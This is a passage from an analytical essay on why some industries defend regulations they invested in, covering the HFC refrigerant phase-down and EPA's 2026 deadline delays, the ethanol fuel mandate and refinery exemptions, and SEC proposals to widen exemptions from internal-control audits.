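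American growers used this second exemption heavily. For 2005, the United States got permission to use more than a third of the amount it had consumed in 1991. Exemptions for Californian strawberry fields continued until 2016. In *From Precaution to Profit* (2013), the sociologist Brian Gareau describes how American negotiators defended the growers' interests under the treaty.

A fridge manufacturer that changed refrigerants could add a few dollars to its price, but a strawberry grower who gave up methyl bromide risked losing part of the crop and competed with growers in Mexico, who had until 2015 to make the change. Most of the alternatives were older pesticides with regulatory problems, and no company could expect to profit from them as much as DuPont hoped to profit from refrigerants. Arysta LifeScience won approval for a new fumigant, methyl iodide, but scientists and farmworkers' groups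 objected that it was dangerously toxic. The company withdrew it from the American market in 2012.

The phase-out therefore had determined opponents and no wealthy industry behind it. It still worked, though about a decade late for strawberries. Growers had to justify their exemptions repeatedly, and the permitted amounts shrank. This procedure helped keep the phase-out in force, as an industry that profited from it might have, because the rule would take full effect unless its opponents kept winning exemptions.

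### The AIM Act and its supporters

Countries agreed in 2016 to cut HFCs under the Kigali Amendment to the Montreal Protocol. By then DuPont had spun off its refrigerant business as Chemours. Chemours and its competitor Honeywell had developed HFOs, and American industry supported the amendment. Congress passed the American Innovation and Manufacturing (AIM) Act with support from both parties in 2020, and President Trump signed it. The Act lowered the cap on American production and imports of HFCs to 60 per cent of the baseline in 2024, and will lower it to 30 per cent in 2029 and 15 per cent by 2036.

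HARDI and PHCC's *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2026) describes what businesses spent to prepare for the switch from HFCs to HFOs. HARDI represents wholesale distributors of heating and cooling equipment, and PHCC represents plumbing, heating and cooling contractors. HFOs are mildly flammable, so equipment makers redesigned their products, distributors adapted their warehouses to new fire codes, and contractors bought tools and retrained their staff. Switching a production line back to HFCs would also involve significant expense. Capital spending by makers of heating, cooling and refrigeration equipment rose from $760 million in 2017 to about $1.25 billion in 2021. These figures cover all of their investment, so they do not show how much went toward the new refrigerants. HARDI and PHCC also wrote the brief to persuade a court that the stakes were high.

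These companies would still have other income if the Act disappeared, since people would keep buying air conditioners. HARDI and PHCC feared that importers who had not paid for a redesign would undercut the companies that had. Customers ultimately pay for the transition through higher prices for equipment and the remaining HFCs.

In April 2025 five business organizations wrote to Lee Zeldin, the head of EPA. They were the Air-Conditioning, Heating, and Refrigeration Institute (AHRI), which represents manufacturers; the American Chemistry Council; the National Association of Manufacturers; the US Chamber of Commerce; and the Alliance for Responsible Atmospheric Policy, the renamed lobby that DuPont helped create in 1980. In their letter (U.S. Chamber of Commerce, *Industry Support for the AIM Act*, 2025), they praised the administration's commitment to deregulation and asked it to keep carrying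 out the Act. They said that their members had already made many of the necessary investments and that a reversal would impose duplicate costs.

The five organizations didn't mention the Technology Transitions rule, although EPA had announced a month earlier that it would reconsider the rule. EPA issued the rule under the AIM Act in 2023 to limit which refrigerants new equipment could use. It covered more than 40 kinds of product and equipment, with most deadlines between January 2025 and January 2028.

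### The delay of May 2026

AHRI had itself asked for changes to the 2023 rule. EPA's *Petitions for Reconsideration of the October 2023 Technology Transitions Rule* lists a joint request from AHRI, the Alliance and HARDI in December 2023, and another from Chemours. They wanted EPA to consider limits on making, importing and installing condensing units, the outdoor part of many home air conditioners. Those limits would have made the rule stricter. Equipment makers and distributors also wanted more time to sell air conditioners they had already made or imported, and EPA gave them an extra year.

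The pressure to delay other deadlines came mostly from companies that buy or use refrigeration equipment. A semiconductor trade association said that chip-making machines with suitable refrigerants would not be ready in time. Supermarkets and cold-storage companies also wanted more time. Food Marketplace, the National Grocers Association and the American Frozen Food Institute had already challenged the 2023 deadlines in court, but E&E News' *Judges grill challengers of EPA rule to cut climate pollution* reported that the judges seemed sceptical of their case.

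EPA published its proposal to loosen the rule in October 2025 and invited public comment. AHRI and the Alliance opposed longer deadlines for commercial refrigeration. On 21 May 2026 President Trump announced the rollback at the White House alongside grocery store owners and supermarket executives. The final rule, EPA (2026), made these changes:

| New equipment | 2023 rule, as first extended | 2026 rule |
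|---|---|---|
| Supermarket systems | GWP limit of 150 or 300 | 1,400 until 2032, then 150 or 300 |
| Remote condensing units for food retailers | GWP limit of 150 or 300 | 1,400 until 2032, then 150 or 300 |
| Cold-storage warehouses | GWP limit of 150 or 300 | 700 until 2032, then 150 or 300 |
| Smaller cooling systems for chip-making | Limits from 2026 or 2028 | Limits from 2030 |
| Laboratory centrifuges and shakers | Limits from 2026 | Limits from 2028 |
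| Home air conditioners made or imported before 2025 | Installation before 2026 | No installation deadline |

EPA estimated that the changes would save equipment owners about $56 million a year between 2026 and 2050. It argued that supermarkets, with profit margins of 1 or 2 per cent, would pass almost all of their savings on to shoppers. Companies that can pass on the cost of a rule usually have less reason to fight it, but here the grocers and the administration could argue that the rule raised food prices. HARDI (2026) replied that the refrigeration limits had not yet taken effect when EPA proposed to relax them, so they could not have made groceries more expensive. It added that EPA's own analysis projected that the delay would raise refrigerant prices by 12 to 24 per cent by 2029.

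### Manufacturers and environmentalists in court

HARDI, PHCC and another contractors' association challenged the new rule in the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., on 24 June 2026. Two more trade groups, AHRI and the Alliance, followed the next day. In July the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an environmental group, filed its own petition, and so did eighteen states together with the District of Columbia and New York City. Yandle's theory predicts this combination of commercial and moral allies.

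According to the Climate Litigation Database's *Heating, Air-Conditioning & Refrigeration Distributors International v. EPA*, the trade groups challenged only parts of the rule, mainly the delays for supermarkets and other food refrigeration. HARDI and its partners welcomed the end of the installation deadline for old air conditioners, which helped their members clear unsold stock. Their allies, the states, challenged the whole rollback. The states could make a climate argument that manufacturers had little reason to make. The manufacturers could document their investments, which made it harder to describe the 2023 rule as something environmentalists had forced on business.

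The defenders did not represent every manufacturer, either. Alta Refrigeration, a Georgia company that builds and installs industrial cooling systems, asked to join the case on EPA's side because it wanted to use a wider range of refrigerants in cold storage. Alta also sued EPA over the new cold-storage limit, and *The Trump Administration Praised a Georgia Manufacturer* (McKenna, 2026) reports that the company thought the rollback had not gone far enough. Four trade associations, led by Food Marketplace, also sought to defend the delay.

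*Industry groups ask DC Circuit to fast-track lawsuit over HFC rollback* (Cheuk 2026) reports that in August AHRI and the Alliance asked the court for a faster schedule, with arguments by December. They said that manufacturers were bearing costs they could not recover. If supermarkets spend the next few years buying HFC systems, the companies that prepared for the original deadlines will not get those sales back, even if the lawsuit later succeeds. The litigation was still under way in November 2026.

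### Why the Act survived and the deadlines did not

The AIM Act sets the percentages by which HFC production and imports must fall and requires EPA to keep them within the resulting limits. An administrator who dislikes the schedule would need Congress to change it. By contrast, the Act says only that EPA "may" restrict refrigerants in particular kinds of equipment. An agency can generally revise such a rule if it acknowledges the change, gives a reasonable explanation and considers how people have relied on the old version. The manufacturers therefore had no right to keep the equipment deadlines, though their investments gave them a strong motive to defend them. EPA said it had considered the companies' reliance on the deadlines and decided that the rule should change anyway.

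The Act did face a constitutional challenge. Choice Refrigerants, which thought it had received too few allowances, argued that Congress had unlawfully left EPA to decide how to divide them. The appeals court in Washington rejected this argument in August 2025, and the case then went to the Supreme Court (No. 25-1079). The Air-Conditioning, Heating and Refrigeration Institute and the Alliance for Responsible Atmospheric Policy warned in their *Brief in Opposition* (2026) that striking down the allowance programme could strand billions of dollars of investment. HARDI and PHCC added that the whole cap would probably fall too, because the appeals court had held that the cap and the programme could not be separated.

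The Trump administration took the same side. The Department of Justice filed its *Brief for the Federal Respondents in Opposition* (2026) with the Supreme Court in May, less than two weeks before EPA published its delay of the equipment deadlines. The Court declined to hear the case on 22 June, according to the Climate Litigation Database's *IGas Holdings, Inc. v. EPA*, which left the lower court's decision in place without endorsing its reasoning. The Court rejects the great majority of such petitions, so the industry's brief may have made little difference.

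Business support probably mattered more in politics. With the Chamber of Commerce and the National Association of Manufacturers defending the Act, Republicans who wanted to repeal it would have had few major business groups behind them. The Kigali Amendment bans trade in HFCs with countries outside the agreement, which gave exporters a further reason to keep the Act. Grocers could also get much of what they wanted from EPA without asking Congress to change the Act.

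The delay could still lead to pressure to weaken the Act later. The Illinois Attorney General, one of the officials challenging the rule, warns that it could bring shortages and price spikes by letting demand for HFCs exceed a shrinking supply. A supermarket that installs an HFC system in 2028 will need HFCs for repairs for years afterwards. When the cap drops by half in 2029, the supermarket's owner will have a reason to ask Congress for a looser cap to protect that expensive equipment.

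## Ethanol producers and the US renewable fuel mandate

American ethanol producers have spent twenty years defending the Renewable Fuel Standard against oil refiners, and they have mostly won. The rule requires refiners to get large quantities of fuel made from crops and waste into the country's gasoline and diesel. Refiners have far more money than the supermarkets that, with a sympathetic EPA, beat the refrigerant companies over equipment deadlines. EPA set record volumes for 2026 and 2027, even though researchers still disagree about whether corn ethanol is better for the climate than the gasoline it replaces.

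### How the mandate works

Congress created the standard in 2005 and enlarged it in 2007. The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, wrote in *Americans for Clean Energy v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2017) that Congress wanted greater energy independence and more clean renewable fuel. The law set a required volume for each year up to 2022, when the total would reach 36 billion gallons. Corn ethanol could supply up to 15 billion of these. The rest had to come from "advanced" biofuels with lower emissions, including 16 billion gallons of cellulosic fuel from grass, straw and wood. For later years, EPA sets the volumes after considering the climate, energy security, fuel prices, rural development and other factors.

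EPA converts each volume into a percentage of the gasoline and diesel that refiners and importers sell. Every gallon of ethanol comes with a credit called a Renewable Identification Number (RIN). Once a refiner buys the ethanol or a blender mixes it into gasoline, the holder can sell the RIN separately from the fuel. Refiners comply by handing in enough RINs each year, so a refiner can comply by buying RINs without handling any ethanol.

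Suppose a refiner sells a billion gallons of gasoline and diesel in 2026. Rigzone's *EPA Adopts New RFS, Leaves Out Renewable Power* gives that year's standard as 15.5 per cent, so the refiner owes 155 million credits, called RINs. At least 64.2 million must come from advanced biofuels, so corn ethanol can supply up to 90.8 million. If the refiner already holds the advanced RINs and blends 60 million gallons of corn ethanol itself, it still has to buy 30.8 million RINs. Ethanol RINs reached $2.07 at the end of August 2026, according to BIC Magazine's *EPA grants 1.76 billion biofuel exemptions, weighs shifting obligations to larger refiners*. At about $2 each, the RINs it has to buy would cost about $62 million.

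Refiners try to recover this cost from motorists. The Fueling American Jobs Coalition, which lobbies for independent refiners, claims in AgriNews' *EPA proposes reallocation of SRE volumes* (2026) that the standard adds 30 to 40 cents to the pump price of a gallon. If every kind of RIN costs $2, the obligation comes to 31 cents for each gallon of petroleum fuel. A gallon of ordinary gasoline is a tenth ethanol, however, and that ethanol generates RINs worth 20 cents. If blenders pass that value on, the net cost is only about 8 cents a gallon. For diesel with little biofuel in it, the net cost is nearly the full 31 cents.

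### Plants, corn and the Midwest

The United States had about 80 ethanol plants at the start of 2005 and about 190 five years later. Annual production grew from under 4 billion gallons to more than 13 billion. The mandate was only one cause. Oil was expensive, blenders received a tax credit for each gallon of ethanol, and refiners needed a replacement for MTBE, an additive that had polluted groundwater. But because of the mandate, lenders could count on demand for ethanol even if oil became cheap again. A large plant could cost $150 million or more, and its owners could do little with it except ferment grain.

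Most ethanol plants are in corn-growing areas. Iowa makes more than a quarter of the country's ethanol, and Nebraska, Illinois, Minnesota, Indiana and South Dakota make much of the rest. Farmers own shares in some of the plants. More than a third of the American corn crop goes to ethanol production, although part of that grain returns to farms as animal feed.

This concentration gives the industry more political power than its size would suggest. Each state has two senators regardless of population, and no Iowa senator of either party can safely ignore the price of corn. Presidential candidates have also spent months campaigning in Iowa because of its early caucuses. Voters in California rarely choose a candidate over a few cents on a gallon of gasoline.

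The producers had organized before the mandate existed. The Renewable Fuels Association dates from 1981, and a second lobby, Growth Energy, began in 2008. Both lobbies work with the national associations of corn and soybean growers, and both defend EPA in court when refiners challenge the fuel volumes it requires. Both intervened on the agency's side in the case over the 2018 rule (D.C. Circuit, 2019), and Growth Energy did so again in the case over the 2019 rule (D.C. Circuit, 2021).

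Ethanol producers would still have customers without the mandate, because ethanol is a cheap way to raise octane and refiners now design most gasoline to contain 10 per cent of it. The Fueling American Jobs Coalition argues that ethanol blending held steady in 2018 even though the EPA excused many refineries from the mandate. By Coate and Morris's reasoning, sales that don't depend on the mandate make it worth much less to ethanol producers than their plants cost. Biodiesel producers depend on the mandate more, because their fuel usually costs more than ordinary diesel. Farmers who bought land while corn was expensive have also made a sunk investment, because their land would lose value if the price of corn fell.

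### The cuts of 2014 to 2016

By 2014 refiners had run into the "blendwall". Carmakers had not designed most engines for gasoline with more than 10 per cent ethanol, so producers could make more ethanol than drivers could use. In 2015 EPA set the total volumes for 2014 to 2016 below those in the law. It relied on two powers: one that applies when cellulosic production falls short, and a general one that applies when there is "inadequate domestic supply" of renewable fuel. The D.C. Circuit gives the volumes in billions of gallons:

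| Year | Volume in the law | Cellulosic waiver | General waiver | EPA's volume |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 18.15 | −1.08 | −0.79 | 16.28 |
| 2015 | 20.50 | −2.62 | −0.95 | 16.93 |
| 2016 | 22.25 | −3.64 | −0.50 | 18.11 |

Producers and refiners both sued, with producers arguing that the volumes were too low and refiners that they were too high. EPA argued that supply was inadequate if the fuel could not reach drivers, whether because too few stations sold it or because drivers did not want it. In July 2017 the court rejected this argument, holding that "supply" meant the fuel available to refiners, blenders and importers, and that EPA could not use this waiver to account for weak demand.

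The producers won back only the 0.5 billion gallons that EPA had cut from the 2016 volume under the general waiver, and EPA did not restore them until 2022 and 2023. The court left the much larger cellulosic cuts in place. The ruling was still valuable to corn ethanol producers. The mandate had helped them finance more than enough plants to make 15 billion gallons a year, so EPA could hardly claim a shortage as a reason to lower the mandate.

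### The senators' revolt of 2017

President Trump's first EPA administrator, Scott Pruitt, came from Oklahoma, an oil state. His proposal for 2018 kept 15 billion gallons for conventional biofuel, mostly corn ethanol, but cut the cellulosic target by nearly a quarter, which the Renewable Fuels Association complained about in *RFA Thanks 38 Senators for Leadership* (2017). In September 2017 EPA also asked for comments on lowering biodiesel volumes it had already finalized.

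Thirty-eight senators from both parties wrote to Pruitt on 5 October. A further letter on 16 October, reproduced in *Senators* (2017) from Sen. Chuck Grassley's office, warned that the change would threaten "business plans and investments already made" based on the earlier rule. Iowa's governor also pressed the White House, according to Farm Policy News' *After Pressure from Senators, Iowa Governor- Trump Administration Signals RFS Support* (2017). Senator Joni Ernst of Iowa had more leverage than the letters offered, because she sat on the committee considering Trump's nominee to run EPA's air office. The committee postponed its vote on him.

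Pruitt met the senators on 17 October and gave in two days later. He promised seven of them in a letter that the final volumes would be no lower than the proposed ones, according to RNG Coalition's *Pruitt Responds to RFS Meetings with Letter* (2017). He also agreed to reject some refiners' request to move the obligation to blenders. The episode took less than a month. The refiners had an administrator inclined to help them, but the president's party could not easily do without its farm-state senators.

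### Exemptions for small refineries

Pruitt kept this promise but weakened the mandate by exempting more small refineries. A refinery that processes no more than 75,000 barrels of crude oil a day can ask EPA for an exemption if compliance would cause "disproportionate economic hardship". EIA, the federal energy statistics office, counts fewer than ten approvals a year for 2013 to 2015 and nearly twenty for 2016. For 2017, Krueger (2019, *US EPA*) reported 35 exemptions worth 1.82 billion RINs.

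EPA usually granted these exemptions after it had fixed the year's percentages, so no other refiner had to make up the missing gallons. The 2018 exemptions removed 7.4 per cent of that year's obligation, according to Hydrocarbon Engineering's *EPA refinery exemptions reduced renewable fuel blending requirements in 2018*. They eroded the mandate because the official volume stayed at 19.29 billion gallons while the amount refiners actually owed fell by 1.43 billion.

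Ethanol and farm groups sued over exemptions for three refineries. In January 2020 a federal appeals court in Denver ruled that EPA could only extend an exemption that had been held without interruption, and few refineries had one. The refineries appealed, and in June 2021 the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 for them in *HollyFrontier v. Renewable Fuels Association*, holding that a refinery could receive an "extension" even after its exemption had lapsed.

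That reopened the exemptions without settling how EPA should judge hardship. In 2022 the Biden administration denied more than a hundred petitions, reasoning that refineries recover the cost of RINs through their prices, but appeals courts threw out most of those denials. The second Trump administration cleared the backlog in August 2025. It granted 63 petitions in full and 77 in part, and denied 28 (Neeley 2025, *EPA Proposes RFS Reallocation Options*).

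### The volumes for 2026 and 2027

After losing the legal argument, producers instead asked EPA to add the exempted gallons to what other refiners owed, which the agency calls reallocation. In *Feenstra Leads Letter to EPA to Support Homegrown Biofuels* (2025), Rep. Randy Feenstra's office announced that the Iowa congressman and 49 other members had asked EPA to reallocate all of the gallons. A December letter from Sen. Ted Cruz's office (2025) opposed any reallocation because it would burden independent refiners that did not qualify for exemptions.

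EPA decided to reallocate 70 per cent of the exemptions for 2023 to 2025. EPA's *Final Renewable Fuel Standards for 2026 and 2027* (2026) sets the totals at 26.81 billion RINs for 2026 and 27.02 billion for 2027, including about a billion reallocated RINs each year. The totals still leave room for 15 billion gallons of conventional biofuel. In *Renewable Fuel Standard (RFS) Program* (2026), EPA concedes that supply will probably fall short of this volume and expects extra advanced biofuel to fill the gap. Biodiesel and renewable diesel producers therefore benefit from a volume that Congress originally chose for corn ethanol.

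On 31 August 2026, EPA exempted 29 small refineries from all or half of their 2025 obligations (EPA 2026). The exemptions totaled 1.76 billion RINs, compared with the 990 million that EPA had expected when it set the volumes. Some of the refineries belonged to Marathon and Chevron, because eligibility depends on the refinery's size, not its owner's.

EPA promised the same day to propose reallocating the 770 million RINs it had not expected. It had earlier said it would not make such an adjustment (Mondaq, *EPA Issues Decisions On Small Refinery Exemptions*, 2026). In his office's *Grassley Statement on Small Refinery Exemptions and Biofuels Reallocation*, Senator Chuck Grassley credited the White House with working closely with him and other farm-state leaders.

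Lee Zeldin, the EPA administrator, announced the proposal on 13 October during a trip to Iowa, three weeks before the congressional elections. AgWired's *EPA Proposes Full SRE Volume Reallocation* (2026) shows him at an ethanol plant with the head of the Renewable Fuels Association. Refiners would owe the extra RINs either in equal parts for 2026 and 2027 or entirely for 2027. EPA is taking comments until 4 December, and a lawsuit over the earlier reallocation is pending in the D.C. Circuit.

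Reallocation also divides the refiners, because an exempted refinery's competitors have to cover its obligation. The American Petroleum Institute, the main oil lobby, objects that this rewards the exempted companies at everyone else's expense. Ethanol producers still call most of the exemptions unjustified, but full reallocation would protect their sales and make the question of who pays a dispute among refiners.

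### Does corn ethanol reduce emissions?

The 2007 law required ethanol from new plants to have emissions at least 20 per cent lower than gasoline's, counting everything from the farm to the exhaust pipe. It exempted plants already built or under construction, which made up much of the industry. In 2010 the EPA estimated that ethanol from an efficient new plant would just meet the threshold by 2022.

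Lark and colleagues challenged that estimate in *Environmental Outcomes of the US Renewable Fuel Standard* (2022), in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. They compared what happened after 2007 with a model in which Congress kept the smaller 2005 mandate. They estimated how much the larger mandate raised crop prices, how farmers changed their land use in response, and how those changes affected soil carbon, fertilizer use and water. They concluded that the larger mandate raised corn prices by about 30 per cent and added 2.1 million hectares of cropland, or 2.4 per cent. Ploughing up grassland releases carbon, and fertilizer gives off nitrous oxide, a strong greenhouse gas. Once they counted these gases, corn ethanol's emissions were no lower than gasoline's and probably at least 24 per cent higher.

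The Renewable Fuels Association accused Lark's team of choosing worst-case assumptions. Farzad Taheripour of Purdue University and colleagues, including researchers at Argonne National Laboratory, replied in more detail. They argued that Lark's team had blamed the mandate for price increases that had other causes, overstated how much carbon the converted land had held, and counted some nitrous oxide twice. Lark and his co-authors defended their results. Researchers at Argonne, which maintains a widely used model of fuel emissions, had estimated in 2021 that corn ethanol's emissions were 44 to 52 per cent below gasoline's.

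Much of this gap comes from land use, and nobody can observe how much land farmers would have planted without the mandate. The National Wildlife Federation, which wants to reform the mandate, helped pay for Lark's study, and the industry has paid for some studies favourable to ethanol, so funding doesn't show which estimates are right. The case for large climate benefits depends on land-use effects being small, which seems optimistic for a policy that uses so much of the corn crop. But if refiners would have bought most of the ethanol anyway, the mandate is responsible for less of the damage and less of any benefit.

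The mandate has missed its target for cellulosic fuel. The target was 16 billion gallons by 2022, but EPA requires only 1.36 billion RINs for 2026, and most of that will be gas from sources such as landfills. DuPont opened a cellulosic ethanol plant in Iowa in 2015 and gave up on it two years later. The law makes EPA lower the cellulosic volume when production falls short, and few companies had working plants to defend. Corn ethanol had weaker environmental credentials, but it had an established industry behind it and kept its 15 billion gallons.

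### Losing the environmentalists

Yandle argued that durable social regulation needs moral as well as commercial supporters. The Natural Resources Defense Council promoted biofuels in the mid-2000s to reduce oil use and emissions, but many environmental groups have since turned against corn ethanol. One of them, the Center for Biological Diversity, sued over the volumes of renewable fuel required for 2023 to 2025. The D.C. Circuit (2025) described the programme as an attempt to promote renewable energy and lower greenhouse gas emissions. It sent EPA's climate analysis back for a better explanation but left the volumes in force.

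EPA raised the required volumes by more than 15 per cent the following year. It put a monetary value only on the rule's costs and energy-security benefits, and said it could not compare all the effects numerically. It justified the increase mainly as a way to promote energy independence and help rural communities. Farmers are popular beneficiaries, so producers can appeal to these aims without help from environmentalists. Even conclusive proof that corn ethanol is worse for the climate than gasoline would probably not end the mandate, because the senators who protect it have other reasons to do so.

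## Accounting firms and US audits of internal controls

American law also requires many listed companies to pay an accounting firm for a yearly audit of the internal checks that keep their accounts accurate. Audit firms have defended this requirement much less aggressively than ethanol producers have defended theirs, and since 2010 Congress and the regulators have exempted one group of companies after another. In May 2026 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock market, proposed to exempt more than half of the companies that still have to comply.

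### Enron and the Sarbanes–Oxley Act

Enron, a Texas energy trader, went bankrupt in December 2001, weeks after admitting that it had overstated its profits for years. It had hidden debts and losses in partnerships, some of which its own finance chief ran. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had approved the accounts. Enron paid Andersen $25 million for auditing in 2000 and $27 million for consulting and other work, which gave the firm a strong reason to keep its client happy. Andersen's staff shredded Enron documents as investigators closed in. In June 2002 a jury convicted the firm of obstructing justice, and by the end of August it had stopped auditing listed companies. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, but the firm did not recover.

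WorldCom, a telephone company that Andersen also audited, collapsed in July 2002 after an even larger fraud. Congress passed the Sarbanes–Oxley Act within days, with three votes against it in the House and none in the Senate. The Act put auditors of listed companies under a new body, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which sets audit standards and inspects firms' work under the SEC's supervision. It also barred auditors from selling many kinds of consulting to the companies they audit, but section 404 gave them a new service to sell, the audit of a company's internal controls.

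Section 404 concerns internal control over financial reporting, the routines that keep mistakes and fraud out of a company's accounts. For example, a company might forbid the employee who approves an invoice from also paying it. Section 404(a) requires managers to assess these controls every year and publish their conclusion. Section 404(b) requires the firm that audits the company's accounts to examine the controls as well and publish its own opinion, called an attestation.

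An attestation would not necessarily have stopped the fraud at Enron. Senior executives took part in it, and controls work badly when the people in charge want to get round them. Andersen would also have given the opinion. The requirement is better suited to finding ordinary weaknesses, such as a finance department with too few trained staff, before they lead to wrong accounts.

### What the auditor does and what it costs

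The auditor first works out where a serious error in the accounts is most likely and which controls should prevent it. It then follows a few transactions from start to finish and tests the important controls on a sample. For example, a manufacturer might record a sale only after a clerk has matched the invoice to a shipping record. The auditor might pick 25 sales from the year and look for evidence that the clerk made the check each time. If the evidence is missing for several of them, the auditor has to judge how large an error could have gone undetected.

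The worst finding is a material weakness, a flaw in the controls that creates a reasonable possibility that a significant error will go undetected. One material weakness is enough for the auditor to conclude that the controls are ineffective, even if the accounts are correct. In an ordinary audit of the accounts, the auditor must also understand the controls and often tests some of them, but does not publish an opinion on them.

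Companies do not disclose what they pay for this separately from the rest of the audit, so the cost has to be estimated. The fullest recent discussion is in the SEC's May 2026 proposal, *Enhancement of Emerging Growth Company Accommodations and Simplification of Filer Status* (2026). It repeats the agency's 2019 estimate of $210,000 per company per year and cites work by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal programmes for Congress. The GAO found that audit fees at 98 companies rose by a median of about $219,000 in the year they lost their exemption, though it attributed only part of the rise to section 404(b). A 2017 estimate put the increase in audit fees at 8.8 per cent, or about $100,000, excluding staff time and outside consultants.

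For a company with $20 million in sales, $219,000 is more than 1 per cent of revenue, compared with about 0.01 per cent for a company with $2 billion in sales. Larger companies pay more, but not in proportion to their size, which is why the exemptions began with the smallest.

### From an easier standard to a $2 billion threshold

Section 404(b) originally applied to companies of every size, but the SEC kept postponing it for the smallest. Companies with a public float (the market value of shares not owned by insiders) of at least $75 million had to comply from late 2004. The first audits were very expensive, partly because the PCAOB's original standard led auditors to test many minor controls.

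In 2007 the PCAOB replaced that standard with one that required auditors to focus on the biggest risks. SEC staff found in 2011 that compliance costs, including audit fees, had fallen after the change. Auditors had less work to bill for, but the requirement had hardly eroded, since the same companies still had to have their controls audited. Dropping pointless tests probably also made the requirement easier to defend.

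The later changes removed companies from the requirement altogether:

| Year | Who decided | Companies exempt from 404(b) |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | Congress, in the Dodd-Frank Act | Public float below $75 million |
| 2012 | Congress, in the JOBS Act | Newly listed companies with revenue below $1 billion, for up to five years |
| 2020 | SEC | Revenue below $100 million and public float below $700 million |
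| 2026 (proposed) | SEC | Public float below $2 billion, and every newly listed company for at least five years |

In 2010, Congress made permanent the relief that the SEC had been renewing for small companies. It exempted every company that was neither an "accelerated filer" nor a "large accelerated filer", and left the SEC to define both terms. This made later exemptions easier, because the SEC had created these categories itself, to set deadlines for companies' reports, and can redefine them without going back to Congress. The refrigerant manufacturers had a similar problem, since their equipment deadlines also depended on an agency's discretion.

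In 2010 Congress asked the SEC to study whether companies with a float between $75 million and $250 million also needed relief. The SEC's staff reported in 2011 that they did not recommend changing who had to comply. The agency nevertheless used its power over definitions in 2020, when its *Accelerated Filer and Large Accelerated Filer Definitions* took low-revenue companies out of both categories. Many of the companies that benefited were biotechnology firms with no product yet on the market.

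The SEC's 2026 proposal would go much further. It would raise the public float at which a company becomes a large accelerated filer from $700 million to $2 billion, and abolish the middle category of accelerated filers. For companies with more than $100 million in revenue, the public float at which an attestation becomes compulsory would rise from $75 million to $2 billion. The SEC estimates that this would exempt another 1,596 companies, about 60 per cent of those still covered. Roughly 1,150 would remain covered.

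The SEC justifies the new threshold by pointing to 2005, when it created the large accelerated category. A threshold of $700 million then captured about 18 per cent of companies and nearly 95 per cent of the market's total public float. It now captures 35 per cent of companies and almost 99 per cent of the float, and raising it to $2 billion would roughly restore the original proportions. This argument is reasonable for filing deadlines, which were the purpose of the category, but weaker for attestations, because in 2005 companies far below $700 million needed those too.

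Newly listed companies of any size would be exempt from attestation for five years. Ho's *SEC Proposes Expanding Sarbanes-Oxley Auditor Attestation Exemptions, Other Reforms to Boost IPOs* quotes Ro Sokhi, a partner at the professional services firm UHY, who named SpaceX, OpenAI and Anthropic as companies that would benefit if they went public. Existing rules generally require companies of that size to have an attestation by their second annual report.

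The SEC had not adopted the proposal by late November 2026. A&O Shearman's *The SEC's Public Company Agenda* (2026), a law firm's review of the agency's plans, gives early 2027 as the expected date for final rules. The firm also doubts that the SEC's current reforms will outlast the present administration.

### What the profession asked for

The Center for Audit Quality, which represents American firms that audit listed companies, responded to the SEC's proposal in its *Comment Letter to the SEC on Simplification of Filer Status* (2026). It supported the SEC's aim of simpler categories and lower costs, but called section 404(b) a meaningful protection for investors and said the proposal extended relief too broadly. It objected most firmly to the five-year exemption for newly listed companies of any size.

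The Center for Audit Quality returned to the subject in September in *ICFR's Role in the Public Company Accountability Framework* (2026). It argued that independent checks become more valuable as companies use AI and other complicated technology in their financial reporting. It also suggested cheaper ways to comply, including clearer guidance and more attention to the largest risks, much as the PCAOB had done in 2007. On the central question, it said only that the exemptions "may be too broad".

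Members of audit committees, the directors who hire and supervise a company's auditor, took almost the same position in the Center for Audit Quality's *ACC Comment Letter to the SEC* (2026). They supported simplification, called the higher threshold too broad and asked the SEC to drop the five-year period. These directors do not earn audit fees, so their support should carry some weight. However, they wrote as an advisory committee of the Center for Audit Quality, so their endorsement is not quite independent.

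Investor advocates were blunter. NASAA (2026), the association of state and provincial securities regulators, asked the SEC not to move the proposal forward. Better Markets, which campaigns for stricter financial regulation, accused the SEC of an "assault on investors". Georgiev (2026), a law professor at the University of Miami, favoured simpler categories but opposed adopting the proposal in its current form. He also questioned whether Congress, by letting the SEC define a few terms, had authorized it to exempt most public companies from rules written for them.

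The companies that pay for the audits were on the other side. According to Ho, the US Chamber of Commerce, the securities industry's association SIFMA and the biotechnology lobby have repeatedly named section 404(b) as one of the most burdensome requirements on listed companies. The Chamber had defended the phase-down of HFCs because its members had invested in it, but its members would save money every year without section 404(b). Mondaq's *SEC's Filer Status Proposal* describes the comments on that proposal as much more divided than those on another SEC proposal, which would let companies report twice a year instead of quarterly and met unusually broad opposition.

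Some accounting firms were already advising companies on how to use the exemption. In *The 404(a) opportunity*, KPMG, one of the four largest firms, tells companies to keep their controls strong and consider paying for an attestation voluntarily. It says those that drop the attestation could test low-risk controls less thoroughly and spend the savings on automation and AI tools. KPMG also includes questions for boards to discuss and a disclaimer that it may not be allowed to sell its own audit clients some of the services it describes. Schneider Downs, a smaller firm, recommends that companies fill the gap with internal audit, which it can help them set up.

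This advice is reasonable for clients, and neither firm tells companies to neglect their controls. But it shows that an accounting firm can earn money from the removal of section 404(b) as well as from the rule. An ethanol plant has no comparable way to profit from the end of the fuel mandate.

### Why auditors did not fight harder

If audit fees at each of the 1,596 companies fell by the GAO's median of $219,000, accounting firms would lose about $350 million a year. The loss could be larger, because these companies are bigger than those in the GAO's sample, or smaller, because the GAO attributed only part of the increase to attestations and some companies would keep paying for them. Either way, accounting firms earn most of their income from other work. KPMG's American firm alone earns more than $10 billion a year from auditing, tax and advice.

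Auditors also have little sunk investment in the rule. They have trained staff and developed methods and software for testing controls, but they can use nearly all of this in ordinary audits. In Coate and Morris's model, a firm has little reason to fight for a policy if it can easily redeploy the investments it made because of it. Audit firms would also keep exempt companies as clients, because listed companies would still need an auditor for their accounts.

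Smaller audit firms may have more to lose than large ones. The SEC expects that large firms with less attestation work could use their spare staff to compete for audits they would previously have turned down, and could take business from smaller firms. It acknowledges that this might make the audit industry more concentrated. A trade body that represents both large and small firms would find it hard to emphasize this point.

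Accounting firms' other income does not fully explain their restraint. Air conditioner makers also had plenty of business that did not depend on refrigerant deadlines, yet they went to court. A loss of $350 million a year would justify a substantial lobbying campaign.

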